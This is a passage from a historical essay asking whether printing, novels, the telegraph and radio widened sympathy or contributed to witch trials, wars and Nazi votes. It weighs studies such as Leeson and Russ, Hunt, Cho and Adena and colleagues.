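Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, attribute the trials to competition for followers between Catholic and Protestant officials, and their statistics don't include the press. Where many people were undecided, they argue, each church used public burnings to show that it was better at protecting them from Satan. In Spain and Italy, where nearly everyone was loyal to the Catholic Church, it could prosecute its rivals directly and had less need to win people over.

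To test whether rivalry between Catholics and Protestants drove witch trials, researchers collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries. They had no good figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they used 424 battles in the wars of religion as a rough measure of the rivalry. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 percent more people on trial, or about 3 percent when they compared each country only with itself over time. Battles in later decades did not predict earlier trials, which is what one would expect if the rivalry was driving the trials. Bad weather, the usual explanation, had no clear effect.

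Battles are a rough measure of competition for souls because they also destroy crops and disrupt courts. The other researchers' findings do not fully fit the theory either. In their data, recent religious battles across the region were associated with more first trials, but battles near a city were associated with fewer.

The timing seems to favor Leeson and Russ's explanation. There were almost no witch trials around 1500, though printers had been selling the *Malleus* for more than a decade. Trials surged from about 1555, when Protestantism gained legal recognition in much of Europe. The second burst of editions began almost twenty years later. Italy took up printing early but had comparatively few trials. Any effect the *Malleus* had depended on officials having a reason to use it.

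Both explanations could be right. If the press helped split the Church, and the split gave officials a reason to hold trials, then printing contributed to the trials even where no magistrate had read a handbook. Printing could also publicize them. After four people were executed at Wittenberg in 1540, a woodcut of their mutilated bodies publicized the execution to the townspeople. But multiplying Rubin's estimate by Leeson and Russ's would not give the size of printing's indirect effect through the split, because Rubin measured a city's official religion rather than how hard two churches were competing for its people.

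### From pamphlets to battlefields

The wars of religion killed far more people than the witch trials, so a link between printing and those deaths would matter more than any link between the *Malleus* and the trials. Printing could have contributed to the wars by spreading Protestantism, which gave rulers with armies rival churches to defend. Only the link from printing to Protestantism has been tested statistically, and that test relies on a doubtful instrument. Rubin, like Dittmar and Seabold, studied religious change, not deaths. Leeson and Russ counted battles, but they did so to explain witch trials and did not examine what caused the battles.

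The later steps also involve more than religion. Princes wanted Church property and independence from the emperor. In the Thirty Years' War, which devastated Germany between 1618 and 1648, hunger and disease killed more people than weapons did. A pamphlet might have made a prince more willing to fight, or made it more embarrassing for him to back down after publicly promising to defend the true faith, but it is much harder to show that pamphlets led to famine.

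The most suggestive case is Magdeburg. In May 1631 imperial troops stormed this Protestant city, and about 20,000 people died in the killing and the fire. Pamphlets and illustrated broadsheets carried the news across Europe. Protestant soldiers reportedly answered Catholics who begged for their lives with "Magdeburg quarter", meaning no mercy. News of the massacre seems to have encouraged further killing, but these soldiers could have heard it by word of mouth rather than from print.

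To show that print added to the death toll, someone would need to compare places the pamphlets reached with similar places they did not. The deaths of printers might make this comparison possible for riots and massacres inside towns, but would help little with a war between princes, whose armies marched through towns with and without presses.

The end of the wars is also hard to explain if the supply of print was their main cause. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let each prince in the Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, which gave his neighbors a reason to try to convert him. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 restored the religion each territory had on January 1, 1624, and kept it in place even if the prince later changed his own. Converting a prince no longer won his land for the other side, so neither church had to trust the other to stop trying. Printers went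 on selling religious polemic after 1648, but the last battle in Leeson and Russ's data took place in 1654.

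## Did reading widen sympathy, or only national loyalty?

By the eighteenth century, printers were selling love stories as well as religious polemic. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt argued that novels written as letters had a large moral influence because they taught readers to feel with people unlike themselves. Her main examples are Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and *Clarissa* (1747–48) and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761).

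Pamela is a maidservant whose master tries to force himself on her, and readers learn this directly from her own letters. Reviewing Hunt's book in the London Review of Books, the historian David Bell recounts that the philosopher Denis Diderot caught himself calling out to Richardson's characters not to believe a man who was deceiving them, and that one reader of *Julie* reported "howling like an animal" at the end. In Hunt's account, reading these novels persuaded people that a servant or a woman had the same kind of inner life as they did, so universal rights came to seem obvious. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 had referred only to the rights of Englishmen, but in 1776 Thomas Jefferson called it self-evident that all men had rights.

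Hunt thinks the same change of feeling turned Europeans against torture. Voltaire took up the case of Jean Calas, a Protestant whom a French court had wrongly put to death in the 1760s. He did not at first think it worth mentioning that the executioner had broken Calas on a wheel, but some years later he called the punishment inhuman. By the 1780s, almost everyone who wrote about torture condemned it. In a 2008 lecture that the Harvard Gazette reported, Hunt granted that it "might be rather a stretch" to link reading a novel to the abolition of torture.

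The psychologist Steven Pinker uses Hunt's idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) to help explain why governments gave up torture and other cruel punishments. He argues that cheap books and wider literacy let people see through others' eyes. Both came before the reforms, so they could have helped cause them. Pinker also offers many other explanations, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books put novel-reading among the "apparently trivial" ones.

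### When torture ended

France fits the argument that reading widened sympathy well. The share of French men who could sign their names when they married rose from about 29 percent in the 1680s to 47 percent in the 1780s, and the share of women from 14 to 27 percent. Publishers brought out 8 new novels in 1701, 52 in 1750 and 112 in 1789. The crown ended the torture of suspects in 1780 and of condemned prisoners in 1788.

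The timing in other countries doesn't fit well with the idea that reading novels turned people against torture and harsh punishment. The English crown issued its last known torture warrant in 1640, a century before *Pamela*. Frederick the Great restricted torture in Prussia in June 1740, five months before *Pamela* went on sale, and abolished it in 1754. Russia abolished it in 1801, when fewer than one Russian in ten could read. As novel reading grew in England, Parliament kept adding hanging offenses, from about 50 in 1688 to more than 200 by 1815.

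Ending torture evidently did not require mass literacy. Monarchs ended it by decree, so only a small circle of rulers and advisers, who read a great deal, had to change their minds. But Frederick had been reading French philosophers, not Richardson's novels. The most influential book against torture was probably Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which argued that torture lets strong criminals go free and convicts weak innocents. This appeal to reason fits Singer's explanation of moral progress better than Hunt's.

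The legal historian John Langbein offered an explanation for the abolition of torture that does not depend on people becoming more sympathetic. Continental courts could convict someone of a grave crime only with two eyewitnesses or a confession, so judges tortured suspects to get confessions. During the seventeenth century, judges gained the power to send people to the galleys or the workhouse on weaker evidence. By the time rulers abolished torture, their courts needed it much less.

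Bell's own objection is that men who read no novels saved the Revolution, while many leaders of the counter-revolution did read them. He found a 1790 speech about the rights of man, given in the dialect of Toulouse to National Guardsmen, men of this kind who probably did not speak standard French. Bell also notes that in the same decades actors began ignoring their audiences and painters began showing people absorbed in their own affairs. Perhaps something else was changing all three arts, and the novel may have been a result of that change rather than its cause.

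Even if novels increased pity, pity does not always protect people. In The Nation, the historian Samuel Moyn cites petitioners from the Paris Commune who, during the French Revolution, asked the National Convention to be inhuman "out of pity and love of humanity".

### Fiction in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested a small part of Hunt's claim. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a few pages of literary fiction were better at judging what others were feeling than people who had read popular fiction or nonfiction. They measured this with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which participants look at photographs of eyes and pick the word that best describes each person's state of mind.

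In *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?*, Panero and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment in three independent research groups with 792 participants and found no advantage for literary fiction. People who recognized more authors' names, a sign of a lifetime of reading, scored higher, but people who are good at understanding others may enjoy fiction more. A 2018 project that repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science* also failed to find the effect. FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an online record of replications, lists one success. But when the team behind that success pooled its result with the original and the other published replications, the average effect was small and could have been due to chance.

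The best summary, *Cognitive effects and correlates of reading fiction* (Wimmer, Currie, Friend and colleagues, 2024), covers more than this one test. It combined 70 experiments and found that reading fiction had an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations (plausible range 0.06 to 0.21), which is close to the usual size for media effects. The effect was larger when the comparison group watched fiction or read nothing than when it read nonfiction, so part of the benefit may come from reading of any kind.

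A quick, large effect now looks unlikely. But these experiments can't show how thirty years of novels affected people who were new to such books. They also mostly measure how well people understand others, not how much they care about them, and someone who understands others well may use that skill to cheat them.

### Selling and opposing slavery

The case that print widened sympathy is stronger where campaigners used it deliberately, and the best-documented example is the British campaign against slavery. But that campaign began late. The Atlantic slave trade peaked in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, more than three hundred years after Gutenberg. In those years, ships carried off roughly 80,000 Africans a year. British ships carried more than half of those taken between 1791 and 1805, according to *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka 2023).

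Print also served the slave trade. Newspapers advertised slaves for sale and offered rewards for runaways, and planters such as Bryan Edwards wrote learned books in defense of slavery. Notes to the book chapter *The Breakthrough 1787–92* cite a 1788 letter to London's *Morning Chronicle* in which an opponent of abolition boasted that 4,580 gentlemen had signed a counter-petition.

In 1787 a mostly Quaker group founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade. One founder, Thomas Clarkson, toured the slave ports, interviewed sailors and collected shackles and branding irons, according to the American Social History Project's *Stowage of the British slave ship Brookes*. In November 1788 he visited Plymouth, where a new local committee used figures from parliamentary hearings to draw a plan of the *Brookes*, a Liverpool slave ship. The London society issued its own version. Princeton's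 *219 years ago • Description of a Slave Ship* (2008) estimates that printers in Britain and America issued more than 10,000 copies between March and July 1789. One Philadelphia printer charged threepence a copy or 18 shillings a hundred, a discount presumably for people who would hand them out.

The plan shows rows of tiny, nearly identical bodies packed into the hull. Clarkson later wrote that it "seemed to make an instantaneous impression of horror" on everyone who saw it. If so, it worked differently from *Pamela*, since it gives the reader no names or letters. The autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, was much closer to what Hunt describes. It came out the same year and went through nine editions in his lifetime.

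Parliament received more than 100 petitions against the slave trade in 1788. Manchester's petition had about 11,000 signatures, equal to a fifth of the town's population. The Commons still rejected abolition in 1791, by 163 votes to 88. Campaigners then circulated a cheap edition of the evidence and a pamphlet by William Fox urging people to give up West Indian sugar. According to the biographical page *Thomas Clarkson*, Clarkson remarked on the pamphlet's "astonishing effect" and thanked its distributors for preparing the way for the next petitions. Parliament received 519 petitions in 1792, with about 400,000 signatures.

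In 1792 the Commons voted 230 to 85 to end the slave trade gradually, an apparent success for print. But the House of Lords stalled, and the war with revolutionary France soon made popular agitation seem dangerous. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807, when there were far fewer petitions than in 1792.

Slavery itself continued in the colonies. In 1833, about a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions against it, and Parliament passed an act to end it. The act paid slave owners £20 million, or 5 percent of the country's annual output. It took effect in 1834 but forced former slaves to keep working as "apprentices" until 1838, when they became fully free. One estimate that Figueroa and Fouka cite puts the total cost of Britain's efforts against slavery at about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Britain gave up a good deal of money for distant strangers, even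 if many voters did not foresee how much it would cost.

### What persuaded Parliament

Print helped to organize the petitions, but it reached people who were already organized. In *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, Huzzey studied the men in Plymouth who asked the mayor to call public meetings against slavery. Attorneys made up nearly a quarter of the signers of the 1826 request, and many of the signers also belonged to the town's new professional societies. They bought tracts from London, but they had learned how to run a meeting from local politics. The mayor's printed reply often listed the men who had asked for the meeting, so the whole town could see that respectable people had committed themselves. Chwe thinks people need this sort of common knowledge before they will act together.

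Religion and occupation also mattered. Figueroa and Fouka found that among prominent men of the period, being a Quaker was the strongest predictor of membership in the abolition society, followed by being a manufacturer. Parishes where industry grew faster sent more petitions. In Parliament, manufacturers were more likely to vote against slavery, and they used more of the language of fairness and harm in speeches on other subjects. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had a known link to a plantation, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests, so opposing slavery cost most manufacturers little. Titled members were less supportive than others, though the gap could be chance. Neither money nor access to books can explain their lower support, since only 7 percent had a known plantation link and noblemen could afford novels.

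Slaves also put pressure on their owners by revolting. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, finds that members of Parliament were more likely to support abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where there had been revolts. Leon-Ablan attributes this to revolts making slaves a worse investment, which made owners more willing to accept compensation. Print may have contributed to the revolts. Samuel Sharpe, who led the Jamaican revolt of 1831, could read and had followed the British debate over slavery in newspapers.

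It is hard to tell how much the tracts and petitions contributed to abolition, but they probably did more to keep slavery on Parliament's agenda for almost fifty years than to make Parliament act in 1807 and 1833.

### Habits of the market

In two 1985 essays, the historian Thomas Haskell argued that trade, rather than reading, had widened people's sense of responsibility. In his example, people know that a stranger far away is starving. They could sell what they own, travel there and bring food, but hardly anyone feels like a killer for staying at home. They have no familiar way of helping, so they see the death as sad but not as their doing. If they could feed the stranger in a minute from their own kitchen, doing nothing would seem monstrous.

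Haskell thought long-distance trade gave people ways of acting at a distance. A merchant had to keep promises to people he would never meet and think about what his decisions would do months later and an ocean away. Someone with those habits could start to see that buying sugar helped keep people enslaved in Jamaica. On this theory, a new medium widens concern when it lets people do something about distant suffering, and just telling them about it may not be enough.

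But slave traders had these habits too. The historian Adam Rothman made this point at a seminar described in *Adam Rothman's Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* (Pinkard 2014). European traders dealt courteously and as equals with their African suppliers, and neither side seems to have noticed the suffering of the people they were selling. *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism* (Sinha 2019) adds that the Dutch were as commercial as the British but never developed a strong movement against slavery. Another critic, John Ashworth, asked why the American South, with its busy markets in cotton and human beings, had not produced one either.

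Haskell could answer that markets made an antislavery movement possible but not inevitable. Anyone who credits print has to say the same about print. The Dutch were among the most literate people in Europe and published books for much of the continent, yet they kept slavery in Suriname until 1863. Most white Southerners in the United States could read, and they had a large literature defending slavery as right.

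### Compatriots

Perhaps reading widened sympathy, but only within a nation. In *Imagined Communities* (1983), the political scientist Benedict Anderson argued that print helped to create nations. Few people could read the Latin of the earliest printed books, so once printers had supplied those readers, they turned to the languages that people spoke. Printers couldn't print in every dialect, so they settled on a smaller number of standard languages. A farmer from Yorkshire and one from Kent could then read the same page, even though they might barely understand each other's speech.

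Readers gradually became aware of others who could read the same page, and of those who could not. Anderson thought newspapers strengthened this awareness. A man who reads one alone at breakfast knows that thousands of people he will never meet are reading it too. He may come to think of them as his own people, and in wartime he may be willing to die for them. Anderson called the nation "imagined" because most of its members never meet, and "limited" because they do not expect it to include all of humanity.

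National loyalty could enormously widen a villager's moral circle. Someone who once cared about 300 neighbors might now care about 25 million French people. But this need not make anyone more universalist, because their concern may stop at the Rhine instead of the edge of the parish.

Language can't be the only thing that sets the border. Spanish America had one print language and broke up into more than a dozen countries. Anderson argued that this happened because each colonial province had its own officials and its own newspaper, which reported local ship arrivals, prices and marriages. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any border will match some officials or some newspaper. France is also hard to explain by language, since a revolutionary survey reported in 1794 that at least six million French people knew no French. The Guardsmen in Toulouse were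 fighting for the nation before they had learned its language, and for the rights of man without having read *Julie*. Speeches and uniforms may have influenced them more than books did.

Hunt deliberately adapted Anderson's phrase "imagined communities". In a passage that Bennett quotes in *The Rise of the Novel and Human Rights*, she describes "imagined empathy" as the foundation of human rights rather than of nationalism. Moyn replies that commitments to human rights and to the nation overlapped from the start. Under France's 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen, all authority comes from the nation, and in 1798 Napoleon told the Egyptians that he had invaded to restore their rights.

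British abolitionists also mixed sympathy with national loyalty. In 1814, after Napoleon's first defeat, they feared that the peace would let France restart its slave trade, and people across the country signed petitions against it. Plymouth's leading citizens approved an address that recalled their joy at Britain's own abolition of the trade. At a meeting in Exeter, the leading men of Devon combined their protest with congratulations to the Prince Regent on the victory. Huzzey considers this campaign the movement at its safest and most conservative. Even Caribbean slave-owners could support its demand, because it applied only to the French.

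## Did the telegraph help states avoid war?

News from France reached the petitioners of 1814 only as fast as a horse and a sailing ship could carry it. The electric telegraph sent words along a wire in minutes, at first over land and from 1851 under the English Channel. In August 1858 engineers connected Ireland to Newfoundland by a cable across the Atlantic, and newspapers on both sides predicted peace.

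A Brooklyn editor called the cable "a civilizer and a peace maker" in a piece kept by the Walt Whitman Archive, though he added that he might be too optimistic. A writer for the *Times* of London thought it had "half undone the Declaration of 1776". *Electrifying America* (The Globalist, 2001), an extract from Tom Standage's history of the telegraph, also quotes an enthusiast who thought it "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist".

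The first news dispatch sent by transatlantic cable announced that Britain and France had made peace with China. According to the Walt Whitman Archive's *Yesterday's Great News*, all the New York papers remarked on the coincidence, and the *Herald* said the moral world must now change its whole face. Fighting in China resumed the next summer, and in 1860 British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace. The cable failed after less than a month. Shortly before that, the British government used it to cancel the departure of two regiments from Canada, which saved an estimated £50,000. There was no lasting connection until 1866.

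The Boston minister Ezra Gannett was less hopeful. In a sermon excerpted in *19th cen tech utopianism Gannett* (2025), he warned that more knowledge does not make people more faithful and often increases "vice and misery".

Half a century later, the journalist Norman Angell made a more careful argument in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He thought the main European capitals now depended on one another more closely than Britain's own cities had a hundred years earlier, because the telegraph spread financial news instantly. If a German army looted the Bank of England, he argued, the resulting panic would ruin German banks too. He claimed only that the winner could not profit from war, though people often remember him as saying that war was impossible.

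### Slow news and fast news

The best case for the telegraph comes from the War of 1812, which began before telegraph cables crossed the Atlantic. The United States declared war on Britain that June, partly over British restrictions on neutral trade. Two days earlier, a British minister had told Parliament that the government would suspend those restrictions. A cable might have prevented the war, although President Madison kept fighting after the news reached Washington because Britain still claimed the right to take sailors off American ships. A cable would have been more useful at the end of the war. Negotiators signed a peace treaty in December 1814, and two weeks later, before anyone in Louisiana knew of it, the British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured at New Orleans.

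People usually take the *Trent* affair as evidence that slow communication can help prevent war. In November 1861, during the American Civil War, a United States warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys. Northerners celebrated the captain as a hero. The news took 17 days to reach Britain, and Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Trent Affair* calls the slowness of messages critical to preventing a war. Britain demanded the envoys back, and Lincoln's cabinet agreed at Christmas to release them.

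The delay did little to cool tempers in London, though. The British cabinet settled on its demand within a week of hearing the news, and soon sent about 11,000 troops toward Canada. The delay mainly gave the Americans time for their celebrations to die down. It also held up a message that could have calmed the British. On November 30 Secretary of State William Seward wrote to London that the captain had acted without orders, but the British foreign secretary did not hear this until December 19, more than two weeks after he had sent his demand.

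Lincoln also had a strong reason to give way that didn't depend on the speed of the mail. *Lessons in Diplomacy* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2017) recounts that he came to agree with Seward that the country, already fighting the Confederacy, couldn't risk a war with Britain.

In *Under the Wire* (2003), the fullest study of these questions, the historian David Paull Nickles argues that the faster pace of disputes encouraged statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed them toward war when a crisis unfolded quickly. He also found that foreign ministries gained more control over their diplomats. But according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book (2003), he disputes the common assumption that the telegraph always took away the independence of diplomats abroad.

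The Ems telegram of 1870 fits Nickles's argument about public opinion better than the *Trent* does. France objected when a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia became a candidate for the Spanish throne. On July 12 the candidate's father withdrew him, and the crisis seemed over. France then had its ambassador demand a promise that the candidacy would never be renewed, and Wilhelm refused. An aide telegraphed an account from the spa town of Ems to Prussia's chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, who shortened it so that the king seemed to have snubbed the ambassador. Bismarck gave this version to the press the same evening, and France declared war six days later.

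TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* suggests that ordinary diplomacy, as practised before the telegraph, might have settled the dispute. That may be true, but Bismarck could have edited a letter just as easily. Publication did at least as much harm as speed, because it turned a private refusal into a national insult that French ministers could hardly ignore. Historians disagree about whether Bismarck had planned a war from the start or took advantage of a French mistake. If he had planned one, slower mail would probably only have delayed it.

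### The telegrams of July 1914

By 1914 the great powers' capitals could all reach one another by telegraph. On July 23, almost four weeks after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. It had timed the demands for the French president's departure from Russia by ship, so that France and its ally Russia could not easily confer. Serbia accepted most of the demands, but Austria-Hungary declared war by telegram on July 28.

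Early the next morning Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and his cousin, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, began telegraphing each other in English as "Willy" and "Nicky". The one clear result came on the evening of July 29, when Nicholas read a message from Wilhelm and called off the general mobilization of his army. His ministers and generals argued that delay would leave Russia exposed, and he ordered the mobilization again the following afternoon. On July 31 Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilizing, and on August 1 it declared war.

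Telegrams also carried contradictory advice. Early on July 30 the German chancellor urged Vienna to accept mediation. Within about a day, the chief of the German general staff was urging his Austrian counterpart to mobilize at once, and Austria-Hungary's foreign minister asked who was in charge in Berlin.

The leaders of 1914 had plenty of messages. But Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilizing, so each day of talks made its plan less likely to work. More messages could not remove the advantage of moving first, as in Fearon's account of first strikes. The telegraph may even have made things worse, since in 1814 a government in Berlin could not have set a 12-hour deadline in St. Petersburg and still hoped to direct its ambassador there.

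How much the telegraph contributed to the war depends partly on an older dispute about what caused it. Reviews in History's *July Crisis* explains that some historians hold the Kaiser and his military circle responsible, while others blame a failure of diplomacy or of the whole international system. The pace of the telegrams hardly mattered if German leaders wanted a war, but if nobody wanted a general war, leaders might have avoided it with a week to think instead of a night.

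In 1917 a telegram helped to widen the First World War. Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war, and promised to help it recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Britain had cut Germany's Atlantic cables in 1914, so his message traveled over a line that President Wilson had let German diplomats use to discuss peace. The line passed through Britain, where naval codebreakers read it. Newspapers printed the offer on March 1, Zimmermann admitted that it was genuine, and the United States declared war on April 6. Historians still argue about how much the telegram mattered, because German submarines were already attacking American ships. But Americans learned from it what Germany really intended, and that made them more willing to fight.

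### Counting disputes

Famous crises are a poor sample because few historians would have written about a quarrel that a telegram quickly settled. A better test compares many pairs of states. Cho (2023) did this for the years 1849 to 1914 in a Seoul National University dissertation, *Nexus between Inter-state Communication Networks and International Conflicts*. Cho matched pairs connected by telegraph with unconnected pairs that were similar in factors such as distance, trade, alliances and past conflict. The main outcome was the number of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

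Cho compared periods of one to ten years before and after each telegraph connection. In almost all of them, the connection had no effect on disputes distinguishable from zero. Some periods showed fewer disputes, but a few unusual cases may account for that. Minor confrontations became slightly more common after five years. With outliers removed, the risk of a dispute was a little over 2 percent higher eight to ten years after the connection, but these disputes went no further than a display of force.

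This weakly supports the pessimists and does not support the people who expected a golden age. Cho still concludes that the telegraph led to more armed conflict, largely because of another comparison, between "hubs" and "spokes". A hub was a state at the center of the network, which could read other states' messages or cut them off. In Cho's account, Britain did the latter for the United States in 1898, when it blocked the Hong Kong end of Spain's only cable to the Philippines.

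Cho reports that disputes between hubs and spokes became more common from the third year after a connection. In the unmatched data, however, connected states tended to have fewer disputes. Matching may have corrected a misleading comparison, but because it reversed the result, the finding depends heavily on whether Cho matched the states on the right characteristics.

Cho also counts 102 victories for hubs in 127 wars, or about 80 percent. This doesn't show that the telegraph won the wars. The hubs were Britain, Germany and the United States, which also had more money, factories and warships than most of their opponents, and states tend to start wars they expect to win. Two of Cho's choices also favor cases in which the telegraph seemed to help. Cho left France out of the hubs because it had not used its central place in the network militarily, and omitted some early fighting in the wars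 of German unification, where armies could not yet use the telegraph effectively. Comparing the same powers' records before and after they had cables would be more informative, since Britain, for example, had already defeated China in 1842 without one.

### Loans and trade

The evidence that the telegraph helped international business is much stronger. Wache (2023), in *Information Flows and Global Capital Allocation*, studied money that borrowers in 33 countries raised on the London Stock Exchange between 1865 and 1914. Cables may have been laid where investors were already sending money, so Wache used seabed ruggedness as an instrumental variable. Rough seabeds delayed cables but did not affect steamships. A new connection increased the flow of British capital to private borrowers by 100 to 200 percent. By comparison, joining the gold standard, which fixed a currency's value in gold, was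 associated with an increase of about 40 percent.

Newspapers seem to account for part of this. British papers printed more articles about a country once it had a telegraph connection, and the estimated effect of the cable shrank considerably when Wache controlled for the number of articles. Public utilities and railways, which had little use for international telegrams, gained about as much as other industries. Londoners who read about Argentina may have become more willing to buy shares in an Argentine railway.

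*Information in the First Globalization* (Cotterlaz and Fize, 2021) separates the effects of private telegrams and public news on trade. In 1859, three news agencies, Havas in France, Reuters in Britain and Wolff in Germany, agreed to divide up territories and share their news, and they added more countries over time. Trade between two countries rose by 40 percent when they got a telegraph connection and by a further 30 percent if the agencies covered both countries, or about 82 percent in total. The agencies had no clear effect without the telegraph. The gains grew for up to thirty years, which suggests that merchants needed time to find partners they could trust.

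These are large gains in cooperation, but neither study measured goodwill. Foreign loans also gave governments new things to fight over. In 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports, partly because the country had stopped paying its debts.

### Was Angell wrong about 1914?

The First World War broke out after decades of growing trade, so many scholars have treated it as proof that economic ties do not keep the peace. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, reply that one war is a bad test of a theory about how often wars happen. So they looked at how European states handled crises from 1871 to 1913.

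In 1913 the main western powers and Russia did an average of 10.3 percent of their trade with each of the others. These states repeatedly came close to war and backed down. Britain and France nearly fought in 1898 over Fashoda, in East Africa, and France and Germany had serious crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. During the 1911 crisis, French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, the German stock market fell, and German financiers asked their government to reduce the tension, which fits Angell's argument well.

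In eastern Europe the average was only 5 percent, and crises there often did lead to war. Serbia fought Turkey in 1876 and Bulgaria in 1885, Greece fought Turkey in 1897, and two Balkan wars followed in 1912 and 1913. The First World War also began there, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose trade with each other had collapsed after a 1906 dispute over livestock. Gartzke and Lupu argue that alliances then pulled in the richer powers. Germany and Russia had promised firm support to partners who had less to lose from fighting.

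This is a good defense of the claim that trade makes war less likely, but the two halves of Europe differed in other ways. The Ottoman Empire was breaking up in the east, which left its neighbors with land to fight over. Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they show a correlation and don't trace how trade affected leaders' decisions. They also cite research that found conflict was more likely to affect trade than the reverse. Russia did 45 percent of its trade with Germany in 1913, more than enough to make a war between them ruinous.

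The Balkan capitals had telegraphs too, so fast communication can't explain why western crises ended more peacefully. If Gartzke and Lupu are right, the telegraph may have made western Europe a little safer by increasing trade there, even if speeding up diplomacy didn't improve it.

### Suffering at a distance

The telegraph also brought news of people in trouble. The usual example is the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which Britain and France fought Russia. In the autumn of 1854, William Howard Russell and other correspondents of the London *Times* described wounded soldiers who lacked surgeons and even bandages. Readers gave thousands of pounds to the paper's fund for the sick within a couple of weeks, and the government sent Florence Nightingale and a group of nurses.

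The telegraph was only partly responsible for readers' sympathy, because the long reports that moved them traveled mainly by ship and rail. The telegraph line did not reach the British camp in Crimea until April 1855. Readers' sympathy also did not make them want peace. In January 1855 the House of Commons voted 305 to 148 for an inquiry into the army's condition, and the government fell. Lord Palmerston, the next prime minister, had promised to fight the war more effectively.

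Judging by donations, concern fell off quickly with distance. A royal fund for the widows and orphans of British servicemen raised nearly £1.5 million during the war, or about £70 for each of the roughly 21,000 British dead. In August 1877 a committee in Madras telegraphed an appeal to Britain for victims of the famine in southern India, and the Lord Mayor of London's fund collected a little over £500,000. At least five million people died in that famine, so the fund raised about two shillings per death. The comparison is rough, since the funds had different purposes and the Indian government paid for most of the famine relief. Still, £500,000 was a large sum to give to strangers 5,000 miles away, and without a telegraph the appeal would have taken weeks to arrive. Merchants also used the telegraph to compare grain prices, and India kept exporting wheat during the famine.

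When London's dockworkers went on strike in 1889, Australians could send them money within a day, as Wache notes. They gave more than £30,000. Many of the donors had been born in Britain or had British-born parents, so they probably did not see the strikers as foreigners.

Colonial governments also used the telegraph to control their empires. When Indian soldiers rebelled against British rule in May 1857, operators in Delhi sent a warning north before the rebels took the city. Two days later, British officers at Lahore disarmed their Indian regiments before most of the men knew about the revolt. Rebels elsewhere cut the wires when they could. By the early twentieth century, Britain and its companies owned about 60 percent of the world's submarine cables, according to a history that Cho cites. In 1902 the empire completed a route around the world that came ashore only on territory it controlled,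 which made it harder for rivals to read or interrupt British messages.

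## Did radio propaganda cause violence?

The public learned what a telegram said only if a newspaper printed it. From the 1920s, radio let one speaker talk to millions of people at once, including people who could not read. In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. He had good reason to exaggerate the importance of propaganda, and historians still disagree about how much it contributed to the Nazis' rise.

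Radio's effects are easier to measure than those of printing because reception depends largely on physics. Researchers who know a transmitter's location and power can use software to predict its signal at any point on a map. Where a hill blocks the signal to one village but not to the next, they can compare the two villages as a natural experiment. However, owners put transmitters where they wanted listeners, so researchers have to allow for distance from the transmitter and for whatever made the surrounding area worth reaching.

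### Two messages from the same towers

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses two abrupt changes in what German stations broadcast. Until 1929 the stations carried concerts, lectures and weather reports but almost no politics. That year the Nazis and other nationalists forced a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War, and the democratic Weimar government began to argue its own case on the radio while keeping the Nazis off the air almost entirely. On January 30, 1933, Hitler became chancellor and gained control of the stations. In the five weeks before the March election he spoke on the radio 16 times, having never done so before.

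Adena and colleagues compared the Nazi vote across more than 900 districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. In 1928, when radio was apolitical, reception made no difference to the vote. In 1930 the party gained less ground in districts with better reception, and in March 1933 it gained more. The researchers estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2, and 41.0 percent in 1933 instead of 43.9.

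This reversal is the study's best evidence. If districts with good reception had disliked the Nazis for reasons unrelated to radio, that would not easily explain why they swung toward the party in 1933. The swing could also have happened because the party had the most voters left to win in districts where it had gained least by 1932.

Weimar radio seems to have been more persuasive than Nazi radio. The researchers estimate that it changed the behavior of about 37 percent of its audience in 1930, compared with about 10 percent for the Nazi broadcasts of 1933. The 1933 campaign was shorter and aimed at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to put voters off a party than to win them over, since those who are put off can stay at home. Both figures rest on a guess that four voters listened for each radio subscription.

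Using a similar method, the researchers estimate that the broadcasts led 58 percent of new Nazi party members to join in the first months of Nazi radio. That seems too high, because many Germans joined that spring to protect their jobs, although the broadcasts may have convinced some of them that Hitler would stay in power.

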